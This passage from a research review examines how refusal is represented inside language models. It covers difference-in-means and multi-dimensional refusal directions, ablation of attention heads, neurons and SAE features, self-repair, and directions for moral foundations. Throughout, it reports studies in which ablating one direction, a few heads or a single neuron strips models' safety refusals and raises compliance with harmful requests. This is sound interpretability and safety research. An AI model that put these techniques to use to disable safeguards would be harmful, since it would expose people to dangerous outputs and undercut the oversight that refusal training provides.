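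The researchers then searched for one direction after another, requiring each to be independent of the difference in means and of all the directions found before it. Results varied so much between runs that they trained several candidates for each direction and kept the best. Every direction they kept removed more refusals than a random one, though later ones tended to be weaker. The search may have become harder with each added constraint, or there may have been few independent directions left to find.

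Wollschläger and colleagues also ablated the independent directions together in Gemma 2 2B. The harmful-compliance rate rose with each direction added, exceeded the rate from ablating the difference in means once four or more directions were ablated, and then levelled off. Ablating several differences in means from different layers brought no such improvement. They conclude that the independent directions capture different aspects of refusal and that several distinct mechanisms drive it.

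The growing effect shows that the directions are not copies of one another, but we would also expect it if their contributions simply added up, and those contributions may all go to the same decision. In the two-number model, setting the first number to zero leaves the second at 1, so neither depends on the other, yet a single component adds them up. (The cosines do shift in such a small model, but they would hardly move in a state with thousands of numbers.) Representational independence means that neither direction lies upstream of the other in the tested layers, but both could still feed into a shared component downstream.

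A direction could affect refusals when researchers manipulate it but play no part in ordinary processing. To check this, the team searched for text that would weaken the first independent direction when appended to a harmful request. The text they found got the model to comply 36 percent of the time, about as often as ablating the direction, so prompts can move the hidden state along this direction. But the search also rewarded text that made the model start with an agreeable answer, so the 36 percent can't be attributed to this direction alone.

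### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also refuse requests that are not dangerous, such as requests to summarise a missing attachment, draw a picture when they can't produce images, or say what they had for breakfast. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compares 11 categories of refusal, mainly in Gemma 2 9B. Seven concern safety or content policy, such as hate speech, help with crimes, and harmless requests that sound dangerous. The other four cover requests that are incomplete, need abilities the model lacks, can't be answered by anyone, or treat the model as human.

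The researchers computed a direction for each refusal category by subtracting the average hidden state on 32 benign prompts from the average on 32 prompts the model should refuse. The cosine similarity between two categories' directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6. It was highest for hate speech and help with crimes (0.92) and lowest for incomplete requests and over-refusal (−0.06), whose directions were nearly orthogonal. Directions recomputed from fresh samples of the same category had an average similarity of at least 0.95, so the differences between categories are not sampling noise.

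The middling cosines are hard to interpret because most categories had no benign prompts of their own, so their directions were computed with one shared pool. Subtracting that pool's average from two different category averages makes the resulting directions more alike. For example, if all three averages are equally long and mutually perpendicular, the two directions have a cosine of exactly 0.5, even though the two categories share nothing.

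Steering results varied less across the directions. The test set had 200 prompts, half harmful and half benign, and the unsteered model had refused half of each group. At the highest dose, each of the 11 directions made Gemma refuse at least 98 percent of the harmful prompts and at least 88 percent of the benign ones. The paper describes this as a single control knob that any of the directions can turn, with nearly the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal.

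This agreement is partly a ceiling effect, because directions can't differ much once a model refuses almost everything. At the next lower dose, over-refusal ranged from 47 percent with the direction for incomplete requests to 100 percent with the direction for crimes. The curves had similar shapes, but the safety directions reached their maximum at lower doses.

The style of refusal clearly differed between directions. When steered along the direction for humanising requests, Gemma refused all 25 harmful prompts in one test by citing its limitations as an AI. With the direction for crimes, it gave ethical or safety reasons in 88 percent of its refusals. Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B showed the same tendency less clearly, and both most often cited safety even when steered along the humanising direction.

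The researchers also tested whether the directions merely reflect the prompts' topics. They rewrote the prompts behind a direction, keeping the topic but changing the natural reason for refusing. Turning safety prompts into requests beyond the model's abilities raised the number of refusals that cited inability from 6 to 26 out of 50. Two other rewrites of safety prompts had no such effect, and three rewrites that went the other way had small effects.

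### Adding is more forgiving than removing

The 11 directions are not interchangeable, because ablating one does not remove every kind of refusal. In Gemma, after one safety direction was ablated, no more than 15 percent of refusals survived in any safety category, but 34 to 45 percent survived in the four non-safety categories. On a second, pooled test set, ablating a safety direction left three quarters of the non-safety refusals.

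This suggests that some non-safety refusals depend on a separate mechanism. Some of the remaining refusals have a simpler explanation, though. If a user asks for a summary of a missing attachment, a sensible model will still ask for the attachment after ablation. The automatic classifier counted some requests for clarification as refusals, and three human annotators disagreed about how to classify such answers.

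Ablating the category-specific directions had even less effect. Gemma normally refused 227 of the requests in the pooled set. For ten of the 11 directions, ablation prevented at most about 3 percent of these refusals, and for the eleventh it prevented 14 percent. Ablating a direction derived from a selected set of harmful prompts prevented 76 percent. Yet all the directions whose ablation had little effect had caused refusals when added.

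A single shared signal could produce this asymmetry. Let s be the shared signal and r a category direction, both of length one, with cosine c between them. Adding r at dose α moves the hidden state by αc along s, so a larger dose can make up for a small c. Ablating r leaves a fraction 1 − c² of the signal, and ablation has no dose that can be increased to remove more. If each category direction combines s with a component of its own at right angles to everything else, the cosine between two category directions is c². If that cosine is 0.5, a typical value, ablating either direction would leave half of the shared signal, which may be enough for a refusal.

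That account can't explain every result. The direction whose ablation ended 76 percent of refusals came from the same dataset as one whose ablation ended about 2 percent, but the researchers had selected different prompts for each. In Qwen 7B, ablating the over-refusal direction alone ended 92 percent of refusals on that model's test set. Any count of mechanisms based on ablating one estimated direction per category would depend heavily on choices such as which prompts to use.

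The paper uses features from a sparse autoencoder to explain the shared control. For each category, the researchers ranked Gemma's 16,384 features at a given layer by how much more often they were active on refused harmful prompts than on answered benign ones. They compared the top 1,000 of each ranking. Between 878 and 893 features, depending on the layer, appeared in all 11 lists. The others belonged to one or a few categories, and the paper links them to particular subjects and styles of refusal, such as legal disclaimers or short expressions of confusion.

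A list of 1,000 features is long enough to include many that hardly distinguish the two groups, so the size of the shared core is uncertain. In a smaller test that provides better evidence, steering along the average of ten top-ranked features again raised both refusal and over-refusal, while randomly chosen features had a much weaker and less regular effect. The labels for individual features are less reliable, because a language model assigned them and the same feature could be about harmful public messages in one dataset and unsupported file types in another.

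### One dominant direction with smaller ones feeding it

In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared a model before and after further training instead of contrasting prompts. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request so that the model will answer it. The model's average harmfulness score on these prompts fell from 0.65 to 0.05.

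For each layer, researchers fitted a linear map from the hidden states before training to those after it, and split the change into orthogonal directions, ordered by size. In one version of the training, a single direction accounted for nearly all of the change in each of the first ten layers. The number of directions rose in the middle of the network and peaked around layer 20.

The largest, or dominant, direction predicted whether the model would refuse. Words for the harmful subject activated it. The smaller directions responded to how a request was framed. One responded to words like "imagine" and "hypothetical" and tended to reduce activation along the dominant direction in later layers. Another responded to mentions of ChatGPT, which are common in role-playing jailbreaks, and tended to increase that activation.

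Ablating the dominant direction at a late layer ended all of the fine-tuned model's refusals. Ablating one of the smaller directions mostly ended refusals of one type of jailbreak, which combines an imaginary scenario with a demand for a cheerful reply, but the model could still refuse the other types. So the model had learned at least one specialised detector, but that detector could not cause refusals without the dominant direction.

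One result does not fit a simple account in which the smaller directions affect refusal only through the dominant one. When Pan and colleagues suppressed most of the smaller directions together, refusals fell, as expected. But the hidden states moved away from the values typical of harmless prompts along the dominant direction. If refusal depended only on whether this value passed a threshold, the model should have refused more. Perhaps later layers also use the smaller directions directly, or perhaps such a large intervention produced hidden states that later layers don't handle normally.

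This method can only find what the extra training changed. The model had already been through refusal training, so the method would miss any existing signals that the model kept using unchanged. The hierarchy therefore describes how one model learned to recognise jailbreaks, and may not describe how it refuses plain requests.

### Larger Qwen3 models

*Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (Winninger, July 2026) challenges the idea that one direction is usually enough. Winninger studied four sizes of Qwen3, a family of reasoning models. He trained a non-linear classifier to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones by their hidden states, then extracted the directions along which the classifier's output changed fastest. The prompts were in four languages and came in pairs with similar wording, such as a plan for hacking a government database and a plan for securing one.

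The table gives the harmful-compliance rate after removing the difference in means, or the first one, three or five of the classifier's directions.

| Model | Unedited | Difference in means | First direction | First three | First five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 20% | 80% | 73% | 72% | 94% |
| Qwen3 4B | 2% | 51% | 52% | 83% | 92% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0% | 7% | 20% | 62% | 73% |
| Qwen3 14B | 0% | 6% | 6% | 17% | 19% |

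Removing one direction eliminated most refusals in the smallest model and about half in the next smallest, but was not enough in the two larger ones. Random directions did not have the same effect. Removing up to ten of them left the refusal rates of the 8B and 14B models unchanged. In the 1.7B model, it raised compliance from 22 to 45 percent, so part of the effect of removing the refusal direction there may be general damage.

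The choice of prompts might explain some of the failure, since a difference in means from topic-matched prompts has failed before. But it can't easily explain all of it, because Winninger also ran the cone search on the 8B model with unmatched prompts, and ablating five directions from that search raised compliance only to 34 percent.

Size alone can't be the reason either, because the original experiments removed most refusals from chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Reasoning may matter more. Winninger took the directions from the end of the prompt, and a decision that forms later, during the reasoning, may depend on different ones. The earlier reasoning that sustained refusals in the experiment by Yang and colleagues can't be the cause, because Winninger edited the weights before the model wrote anything.

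Adding the first direction made the 8B model refuse harmless requests. Adding the second caused a few refusals before the output turned to nonsense, and adding the third, fourth or fifth had almost no effect. Winninger does not know whether this pattern reflects the structure of refusal or a mistake in the implementation. The two language models that judged the answers agreed 84 percent of the time, so the scoring was also rough. In the 14B model, even removing five directions left most refusals in place, so either its refusals depend on many more directions or the method missed the important ones.

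### Several mechanisms or one decision with several handles?

Wollschläger and colleagues interpret these directions as evidence that a model contains separate computations that each lead to refusal, at least some of which could work without the others. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* is closer to the rival interpretation, that many features contribute to a single decision. Researchers can then influence that decision through many directions.

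| Observation | Several mechanisms | One decision, several handles |
|---|---|---|
| Any direction in a cone affects refusal | Directions may act on different mechanisms | All overlap with one signal |
| Removing more independent directions has a growing effect | Each removal disables another mechanism | Each removal takes away more of one signal |
| Eleven different directions all raise refusal and over-refusal | Needs a further explanation | Expected |
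| Non-safety refusals partly survive removal of a safety direction | Expected | Needs a further explanation, such as requests that no model could fulfil |
| Removing the dominant direction ends refusals after jailbreak training | Needs a further explanation | Expected |
| Larger Qwen3 models resist removal of one direction | Expected | Possible if one direction captures only part of the signal |

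The cones, the joint ablations and the Qwen3 results fit either interpretation, although the first two look like the most direct evidence for several mechanisms. The jump from 20 to 62 percent in the 8B model resembles what happens when a backup fails, but a refusal rate can jump in the same way when a single sum falls below its threshold. A continuous measure of the model's tendency to refuse, taken after removing the first direction alone, the later ones alone and all of them together, would help to distinguish a backup from a sum. The weak effect of adding the later directions is also ambiguous. A separate mechanism should be able to cause a refusal by itself, but adding a direction that influences a shared decision should also shift that decision.

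*Refusal Is Complicated As Hell*, a forum post with early results, describes two nearly orthogonal directions for two categories of harm in a Gemma model and reports steering them separately. The post cautions that it cannot yet prove that directions with different geometry have different causes. One direction seems to carry both the category of harm and vocabulary. The other seems to carry mostly vocabulary, so it may have more to do with how the model words a refusal than with whether it refuses.

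For refusals on safety grounds, current evidence suggests that several detectors feed into a largely shared decision. The strongest support comes from Pan and colleagues, who ended refusals by removing the dominant direction while leaving the smaller ones in place. Detection is redundant, since a request that escapes one detector may still activate another, but the decision itself has little redundancy. Refusals for other reasons seem to rely at least partly on a different mechanism, and the larger Qwen3 models may use more directions for the shared decision or have more than one such decision.

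## Removing heads, neurons and sparse features

Ablating a direction removes a signal from the hidden states no matter which parts of the model produced it. To find out which parts produce a refusal, and whether others can replace them, researchers ablate individual attention heads, MLP neurons or SAE features. Their results seem to contradict each other. In some studies, disturbing one head or one neuron ends most refusals, while in another the model kept refusing whichever single head the researcher removed. How the rest of a model responds to an ablation partly explains the difference.

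### How self-repair hides an important part

Researchers first described self-repair in tasks much simpler than refusal. McGrath and colleagues studied factual recall and found that removing a layer often lowered the logit of the model's answer by less than the layer's direct effect, the amount its own output adds to that logit. One reason is that a later attention layer contributed more. The other is that late MLP layers routinely lowered the logit of the model's preferred answer, which the researchers call erasure, and they lowered it less once an attention layer supporting that answer was removed.

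Either reaction can make an important part look unimportant. In two invented models, one part adds 1 point to the case for refusing and a second part reacts to it.

| | First part | Second part | Total | Second part once the first is gone | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | 1 | −0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Backup | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

In both models, removing the first part causes a drop of only 0.3 points, although its direct effect is 1, and the missing 0.7 counts as self-repair. But only the second model has a backup, because it keeps 70 percent of its support for refusing while the first loses all of it. In the 32-layer model that McGrath and colleagues studied, attention layers contributed more than MLPs to the reaction to early ablations, but almost all of the reaction to ablating layer 23 came from MLPs that erased less. Much of the repair they measured was therefore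 reduced erasure, as in the first model.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended this work from whole layers to single attention heads and from factual prompts to ordinary text. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on a logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for the other 0.3. They found such repair in several model families, but it was partial and varied widely from one token to the next, even for the same head. Sometimes, though, it exceeded the head's original effect, so the model predicted better without the head.

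LayerNorm is one reason that removing a head can change a logit less than the head's contribution would suggest. It rescales the model's final hidden state to a standard size before the model turns that state into logits. Suppose the final state is (3, 4), which has length 5, and the logit for "Sorry" is the first number divided by the length, or 0.6. One head contributed (1, 1). Without it, the state is (2, 3), with a length of about 3.6. If the model still divided by 5, the logit would fall to 0.4, but it divides by 3.6 and gets 0.55. The rescaling offsets about three quarters of the loss without any other component taking over the head's role.

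Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling restores around 30 percent of a removed head's direct effect, averaged over many layers, though they treat this as a rough indication. This kind of repair doesn't protect refusals, because the final rescaling multiplies every logit by the same factor and so can't change whether "Sorry" gets a higher logit than "Sure".

The other cause of repair that Rushing and Nanda identified is anti-erasure, in which individual neurons that had been counteracting a head's output do so less once the head is removed. In many cases, a handful of neurons in the last MLP layer were responsible. In Llama 7B, the most active of these neurons compensated for at least 10 percent of one head's direct effect in over 40 percent of the cases examined. But different neurons did this on different prompts. For one head in a small model, no neuron ranked among the ten with the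 largest repair effect on more than 16 percent of the tokens, so a list of repairing neurons from one set of prompts may be of little use on another.

### Does anything actually switch on?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair is not a reaction to damage. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that accounted for 53 to 57 percent of the preference for the right answer. They then changed the signal in these neurons in steps, from its normal value through a neutral one to its opposite, instead of deleting it. If a component switches on when the signal fails, its response should stay flat and then jump, whereas if it always works against the signal in proportion to the signal's strength, its response should change linearly.

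The relationships were mostly linear. Of 81 later neurons and other small components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were "counterweights" that worked against the signal. Lines fitted at three steps also predicted the results at two intermediate steps reasonably well. The researchers conclude that the counterweights do the same thing before and after an ablation, but with a different input. In GPT-2 small's name task, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same pattern, and all seven were counterweights. Rescaling explained at most 4.5 percent of the changes they checked. This need not contradict Rushing and Nanda, because reversing a signal doesn't necessarily shrink the hidden state as removing a head does.

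A fixed counterweight can still be a backup. If s is the first part's output in the invented models, the second part contributes −0.7s in the erasure model and 0.7(1 − s) in the backup model. The slope is the same in both, but when s is zero the second part contributes nothing in the erasure model and 0.7 in the backup model. That contribution determines whether the behaviour survives. Ahmad and colleagues' finding therefore changes the account of how backups work without showing that there are none, and it comes from a single task with a one-word answer. For refusals, the question is whether enough remains after an ablation for the model to keep refusing.

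### Refusal features that were inactive at first

McGrath and colleagues left open whether features, like layers, compensate for one another. Prakash, Jie and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* that refusal features do. They studied Gemma-2-2B-IT and LLaMA-3.1-8B-IT with 861 harmful prompts, of which the unmodified Gemma model answered only 4 and the unmodified LLaMA model only 71.

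For each prompt, the researchers started with the SAE features most closely aligned with the refusal direction and added more until ablating the set made the model answer. Refusals often begin with "I", so they then measured how much each small block of features affected the probability of that word at the start of the answer, and dropped the blocks that had little effect. They repeated this pruning with three random orders and kept only the features that survived every time. Across all prompts, this left 2,538 features in Gemma and 110 in LLaMA. Ablating them raised the harmful-compliance rate to 33 percent in Gemma and 70 percent in LLaMA.

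About two thirds of the features in each set, 1,656 in Gemma and 77 in LLaMA, were inactive on the prompts for which the search had selected them. Ablating an inactive feature means setting a zero to zero, so leaving these features out of the ablation should have made no difference. Yet leaving them out reduced the number of prompts answered from about 284 to 103 in Gemma and from about 603 to 372 in LLaMA.

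Ablating the active features must have switched on some of the inactive ones, because including the inactive ones in the ablation could not otherwise have mattered. Prakash and colleagues go further and call this "direct evidence" of the Hydra effect, in which dormant features take over the work of refusing. Holding an inactive feature at zero keeps it at its original value, and Gong and colleagues ran the same kind of test on GPT-2 small's backup heads. After removing the main heads, they froze the backups at their original outputs, and the model's preference for the correct name shrank sharply.

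### Backup or artefact?

The location of the newly active features raises doubts about the LLaMA results. Of the initially inactive features that affected the outcome, 74 percent switched on at system tokens, and about 97 percent of those did so at the marker that begins every text. Attention heads have no earlier tokens to read at this marker, so its hidden state is the same for every request, harmful or harmless, unless the researchers ablate different features for different requests. A feature that switches on there must be reacting to the ablation itself rather than to signs of harm that the ablation missed.

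Such a feature could still influence the answer, because the model can attend to the first token when processing later ones. But Rushing and Nanda warn that ablations can put a model into internal states that no real input would produce, where its behaviour is hard to interpret, and this looks more like that problem than a second harm detector. The objection is weaker for Gemma, because its features activated on a range of tokens and the opening marker accounted for only 16 percent of the activity.

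Prakash and colleagues scored outputs with a classifier that detects harmful content, partly so that incoherent output would not count as a successful attack. An ablation that omits the inactive features could therefore be scored as a failure either because the model refuses or because it produces nonsense, and the drop from 603 to 372 does not show how much each contributed.

The SAE could also produce this pattern when the model has no backup. Suppose the model has only one signal for weapons requests, while the SAE has a specific feature for requests for weapons instructions and two broader ones, for danger and for instructions. On a weapons request, the specific feature is enough to represent the signal, so the broader ones stay at zero. If an ablation at an earlier layer removes part of the signal, the broader features may fit the remainder better and become active. Ablating those too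 ends the refusal because it removes the rest of the same signal.

Prakash and colleagues also forced the initially inactive features to high values in Gemma and asked about the benefits of meditation. The model produced warnings that meditation was potentially harmful and, at higher values, refusals. These features can therefore push Gemma towards refusal, although many directions can do that when added to a model's activations. The same test in LLaMA produced no clear refusals, only stray uses of the word "no".

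The other test was a control in which the researchers ablated, for each prompt, as many randomly chosen active features as their search had selected. LLaMA then answered none of the prompts and Gemma answered five, so it matters which features are ablated. But the control did not match how much the original ablation disturbed the model, and it could not show whether the inactive features respond specifically to the loss of refusal features. Gong and colleagues used a stricter control for the name task, removing other trios of heads that matched the real trio in damage, overall change to the model's output and depth. An equivalent test for refusal would ablate unrelated features with the same overall effect and check whether the same inactive features switch on.

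So far, the evidence for real compensation is stronger in Gemma than in LLaMA. Even in Gemma, ablating all 2,538 features ended only about a third of refusals, so the search probably missed much of what supports them.

### Lists of features depend on the search

A third stage of the same study shows how much the number of "refusal features" depends on the method. The researchers trained a factorization machine, a classifier that uses pairs of features as well as single ones, and added the features it treated most like those already found. The published version gives totals of 2,702 features for Gemma and 556 for LLaMA. A 2025 preprint by Prakash and colleagues has the same figures for the earlier stages but gives totals of 3,178 and 1,509 for this one. The larger sets were no better at ending refusals. In the published version, compliance fell from 33 percent with the smaller set to 31 percent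 with the larger one in Gemma, and from 70 to 57 percent in LLaMA.

In LLaMA, ablating only the added features ended refusals in 330 of 372 cases. It also turned off 12 percent of the original features that had been active and reduced the activity of the others by 81 percent, so the added features seem to help activate the original ones rather than form a second mechanism. In Gemma, ablating only the added features ended refusals in just eight cases.

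Prakash and colleagues also infer that refusal features interact non-linearly, because ablating the features that a linear probe ranked highest made LLaMA answer only 101 prompts. But the comparison favours the factorization machine, which ranked features by their similarity to ones already known to affect refusal, whereas the probe ranked them by how well they predicted harmful prompts. How well a feature predicts harmful prompts is a poor guide to whether it causes refusal here. In another test, ablating features just because they were active on a harmful prompt brought compliance to at most 10 percent in Gemma and 7 percent in LLaMA.

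The features' meanings are also uncertain. Most of the selected features had descriptions related to programming or punctuation, and only some concerned harm or violence. Three annotators judged which kinds of harm a sample of LLaMA's features represented, and their majority label matched the kinds of harm on which the features were active only 13 percent of the time. Prakash and colleagues also cite a finding that two SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points share only about 30 percent of their features. A count such as 1,656 therefore depends on the particular SAE as well as the model.

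Intervening on SAE features also reduces general ability. Ablating the selected features made the models slightly worse at predicting text than ablating the refusal direction did, which Prakash and colleagues attribute to the features covering directions besides refusal. When they ablated larger sets, LLaMA's output degenerated. They also cite O'Brien and colleagues (2024), who steered refusals in the small model Phi-3 Mini by fixing SAE features at chosen values and found that this can harm overall performance. SAE features therefore offer more detail than a single direction about what a model represents, but intervening on them doesn't have fewer side effects.

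### A few heads, or no head at all?

Attention heads and neurons are actual parts of the network, so counting them does not depend on a learned dictionary. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, conclude that very few heads matter for safety. For each harmful request, they ablated every head in turn and picked the one whose removal most changed the model's predictions. Ablating that head alone raised the rate of compliance with harmful requests from 4 to 64 percent in Llama 2 7B and from 27 to 55 percent in Vicuna 7B, a model built on the same base.

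They also searched for heads that matter across a whole set of requests. Ablating three of these heads, which contain 0.018 percent of the model's parameters, brought compliance in Llama 2 to 72 percent. They compared this with two methods that each change about 5 percent of the parameters. One by Wei and colleagues (2024), which edits selected parts of the weight matrices, reached 73 percent compliance, and one by Jianhui Chen and colleagues (2024), which targets neurons, reached 64 percent. The share of parameters changed shows how small an edit can be, but it is weak evidence about redundancy, because a tiny edit can disturb a signal that many other parts of the model use.

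The effect depended heavily on the ablation method. In one version, the head paid equal attention to all earlier tokens, so it still added to the hidden state but no longer selected relevant information. In the other, the researchers shrank the head's output nearly to zero. The table shows the change in Llama 2's harmful-compliance rate, in percentage points, on two sets of requests.

| Ablation | Heads selected for | One head | Three heads |
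|---|---|---|---|
| Equal attention | all requests | +58 to +63 | +68 to +72 |
| Output shrunk | all requests | −1 to +1 | −1 to +2 |
| Equal attention | each request | +62 to +66 | +33 to +39 |
| Output shrunk | each request | +3 to +7 | +32 to +41 |

Zhou and colleagues interpret the first two rows as a sign that these heads extract essential information about harm, and suggest that redundancy elsewhere hides the loss when a head's output shrinks. But equal attention might also make a head push against refusal, as well as removing the information it supplied. Suppose a model refuses with a margin of 3 points, and one head supplies 1 of them. Without that head, the margin is 2 and the model still refuses. But if equal attention makes the head write −3 instead of 1, the margin drops to −1 and the model no longer refuses. Changing the head's output would then easily disrupt refusal, even though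 its normal contribution is small and replaceable. The two ablations also selected mostly different heads, so the table doesn't compare their effects on the same heads.

The result in the last row looks most like redundancy. Shrinking one head hardly changed compliance, but shrinking three changed it a lot. Other heads may have made up for the first loss, or each head may have contributed a share and the third loss took the total below the threshold.

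In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) found that ablating single heads or a middle attention layer left a small Qwen model's refusals intact. Ablating the first attention layer produced only gibberish.

This is compatible with the results for Llama 2, where shrinking any one head also had little effect. The large effects there came from making a head produce the wrong output or from removing several heads. Removing one head could also shrink the margin by which a model refuses without changing its refusal rate, so each head might contribute a share, like the five signals in the earlier example. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) supports this idea. It ranks heads by how strongly they write along the refusal direction, and reports that masking a small group of the top-ranked heads gets past the model's safeguards.

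Other heads suppress refusal. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) identifies such heads in reasoning models and reports that weakening just 3 percent of them reduced harmful outputs to below 10 percent. Whether a model refuses therefore depends on the balance between heads that promote refusal and heads that suppress it, and ablating both kinds may have little net effect.

### Why one neuron might matter when no head does

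The strongest claims that refusal depends on only a few components come from studies of neurons. *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that suppressing one MLP neuron is enough to disable refusal in models of widely different sizes, and that these neurons already exist before safety training. *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026) identifies larger sets of neurons that are active on harmful prompts but not on ordinary ones. Disabling them greatly increased compliance with harmful requests in several languages, while disabling a control set had little effect. Models also tended to have weaker safeguards in languages with fewer of these neurons.

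A model can have many interchangeable heads and still depend on one neuron. Suppose five heads each bring in evidence that a request is harmful, and a later neuron becomes active when at least two of them do. The model would still refuse after losing any one head, but not after losing the neuron. This arrangement would fit the earlier findings that several detectors feed a largely shared decision. It remains a hypothesis because the studies of heads used different models from the studies of neurons, and no study traced the signal from the heads to the neuron. The effect of suppressing a neuron also depends on the value researchers set it to, since an extreme value might introduce a false signal, as making a head attend equally to all available tokens may do.

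Zhou and colleagues provide some evidence that refusal training changes the attention heads less than it changes how other parts of the model use their output. When they restored the chat model's attention weights from before that training and left everything else unchanged, the model remained almost as safe. Apparently, the heads could supply what refusal needs even before the training.

The clearest evidence that dormant neurons can take over refusal comes from a model trained to have backups. *Moving the Safety Barrier* (2026) describes removing the neurons on the model's main refusal route, looking for others whose activity then jumped, and removing those too. The second removal weakened refusal further, so the newly active neurons had been supporting it. Repeating the search after each removal turned up different sets of neurons. *No Single Neuron of Failure* (2026) likewise trains models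 to spread refusal over more neurons, on the grounds that ordinary safety training leaves it dependent on a few.

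## Moral judgments: a shared evaluation circuit or separate moral features

When a language model calls an act wrong, it could be using a signal for one kind of wrong, such as cruelty, or a broader signal for morality. It could also be using a still broader signal that covers bad manners and bad luck as well. Damage to a shared signal would affect every verdict, while damage to one of several separate signals may leave the others intact. As with refusals, researchers have found many directions that seem to be about morality, and they disagree about whether these reflect separate mechanisms.

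### Directions for moral foundations

Moral foundations theory, from psychology, holds that people's moral judgments draw on five distinct concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, with liberty sometimes added. A rival theory holds that all moral judgments are based on perceived harm.

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction for each of the first five foundations in 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Half were base models, which have not been trained to act as assistants. For each foundation, they used about 200 one-sentence scenarios in which someone violates it and a similar number in which someone only breaks a social convention. They took the difference in means between the two sets as the direction at each layer.

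They then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. In all seven base models, posts about a foundation tended to score higher along its direction than non-moral posts did, so these distinctions arise before assistant training, like the one between harmful and harmless requests. Authority was the easiest foundation to pick out, but in the median base model, a post about authority scored higher than a non-moral post only 61 percent of the time, where chance is 50. For loyalty it was 56 percent. These figures come from the layer where the separation was largest, so they somewhat overstate it. Sanctity was distinct from the other foundations in 12 of the 14 models, while loyalty and authority nearly coincided in all of them.

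In four models, the researchers also picked the ten SAE features closest to each direction. Some of these features covered only part of a moral foundation. In the assistant version of Llama 3.1 8B, for example, one care feature was most active on descriptions of physical suffering and another on emotional distress.

Steering provides the causal evidence. Adding a foundation's direction raised a model's score for that foundation on a moral questionnaire, and subtracting it lowered the score, roughly in proportion to the amount added or subtracted, in 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation. In most of the cases the researchers compared, steering with the ten SAE features had a larger effect than steering with the direction. However, they tried every layer and kept the one with the steepest rise. The scores also cover only the matching foundation, so they don't show whether steering towards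 care also affects fairness.

Steering along the difference between care and authority is a better test of selectivity. Yu and colleagues checked six outcomes on a separate questionnaire about values, and 76 percent of the shifts were in the direction psychologists would predict. However, some of these outcomes are averages of others, so the six are not independent.

Yu and colleagues conclude that models have partly separate mechanisms within shared representations. Their method is better suited to finding the separate mechanisms, because subtracting the average for broken conventions removes whatever moral and conventional violations have in common. If a model had a large signal for bad conduct of any kind and a small one for care, the subtraction would leave mostly the care signal.

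### A shared component with an uncertain meaning

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) examines what the representations of different moral foundations share. Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe for each of six foundations on three base models from the open OLMo family, with up to 7 billion parameters. Each probe was trained to distinguish moral sentences from neutral ones of similar length, structure and topic, and its weights define a direction in the model's activation space.

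In the smallest model, the six moral directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.26, so they were distinct but had something in common. The same procedure gave an average of only 0.013 for six non-moral properties, including tense, sentiment and topic. But comparing the non-moral properties with one shared pool of neutral sentences, instead of matched ones, raised their average to 0.53. A shared comparison group can therefore make unrelated directions look alike, as the earlier calculation for categories of refusal suggested.

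It is unclear what the moral directions have in common. Moral sentences tend to be emotional, and Reblitz-Richardson notes that he did not test whether emotional but non-moral sentences share the component. The comparison set also contained nothing about manners or prudence, so the component may represent evaluation in general. Probes could easily read the moral foundations from the hidden states, but when he grouped the hidden states of moral sentences without using the labels, the groups hardly matched the foundations. This suggests that the foundations are not the main way the hidden states differ.

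His causal checks are preliminary. Ablating a foundation's direction in the 7-billion-parameter model disturbed text about that foundation more than text about the others, and adding the direction had a larger effect at higher doses. He ran neither test with random directions, so the results could partly come from intervening on any stable direction. The largest steering effects also came at doses far outside the model's normal range.

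### Pairs that separate morality from manners

In both studies, the meaning of a "moral" direction depends on what the researchers compared moral text with. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) centre their experiment on that comparison in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*. They start from prompts such as "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally", which a model might complete with "justified" or "wrong". A component that changes the answer could respond to moral content, to the evaluation of conduct by any standard, or just to the word "morally".

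To tell these apart, they wrote pairs of short phrases in which one version is better than the other by some standard. The two versions differ by at most three tokens.

| Standard | Better | Worse | Rest of the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral | Comforting | Mocking | a crying child at the playground |
| Etiquette | Greeting | Avoiding | the host when you arrive at a party |
| Prudence | Inspecting | Forgetting | the tent before the first camping trip |
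| Evidence | Verifying | Trusting | a surprising statistic before citing it |

Other pairs concerned taste, such as trimming or hacking a hedge. Descriptive pairs involved no conduct and compared, for example, a harvest after steady rain with one after a severe drought.

Five people rated 242 pairs without knowing which standard the researchers had in mind. The researchers kept the 227 pairs on which at least four raters agreed with the intended better version and the intended kind of standard. Of these, 80 were moral, 107 involved another norm and 40 were descriptive. On a scale from 0 to 3 for how much morality was at stake, the raters gave the moral pairs an average of 2.8 and the pairs about other norms an average of 0.2.

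Each phrase appeared in two main forms, one ending in "is morally" and one ending in "is". Two example sentences preceded it, one calling a sunny day good and the other calling a flat tire bad, to make the model more likely to continue with a verdict. The score is the total probability of 14 approving words, such as "acceptable", minus that of 14 disapproving words. The difference in score between the two versions of a pair measures how much more the model's predictions favor approval for the better version.

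The 14 models came from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families and had 1 to 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Half were assistants, but all received plain text to complete, without the chat format. The results therefore describe how models finish short English sentences. They do not show how models answer users or whether refusals draw on the same signals.

### Why most heads looked moral at first

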